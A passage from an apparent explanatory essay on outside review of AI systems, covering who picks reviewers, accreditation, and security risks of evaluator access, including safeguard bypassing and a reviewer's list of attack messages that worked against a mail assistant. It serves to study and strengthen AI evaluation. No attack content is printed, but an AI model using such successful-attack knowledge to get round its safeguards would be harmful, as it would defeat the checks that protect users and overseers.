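None of these terms changes who picks the reviewer. The policy think tank interface recommended that the EU require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only when a four-week search finds nobody qualified. It also recommended that the EU's AI Office accredit assessors. Accreditation would exclude firms that are incompetent or not independent, but a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on the list. The minimum scores in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot address this problem because no contract between developer and reviewer can lower them. Seth and Sankarapu also suggest public-interest funding for evaluators, which would weaken their financial tie to developers.

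The mail assistant's maker could do something similar on a small scale. It could let its largest customers choose the reviewer from an accredited list. The maker would pay the full fee before the work starts and agree in the contract that the reviewer may publish the result. A maker confident in its product would lose little by this, and a customer could check all three terms without understanding the test.

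### The risk of letting outsiders in

Reviewers with deep access can also become a security problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access, at which reviewers see some internals or more detailed documents. With white-box access, they see everything, including the training data. Deeper access allows more accurate assessments but does more harm if something goes wrong.

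The report, from the British defence institute RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the review has ended

Google supported the project, and developers have a commercial interest in keeping access limited. But Hurel and colleagues also argue that too much caution leaves evaluators without the information they need.

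The proposed remedies come from ordinary computer security. Reviewers should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and the contract should assign each control to the developer, the reviewer or both. An enclave or a secure room on the developer's premises reduces the risk further. But either arrangement also puts the reviewer's work on the developer's machines, where the developer could see which attacks succeed and train the model against them before the report comes out. The EU code therefore forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission.

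The most dangerous product of a review of the mail assistant may be the reviewer's list of messages that work. The maker should have the reviewer keep the list encrypted, share it only with the engineers fixing the flaw, and use accounts that expire when the review ends. A reviewer who only judges the claim needs to know how many messages worked and under what conditions, but doesn't need the messages themselves.
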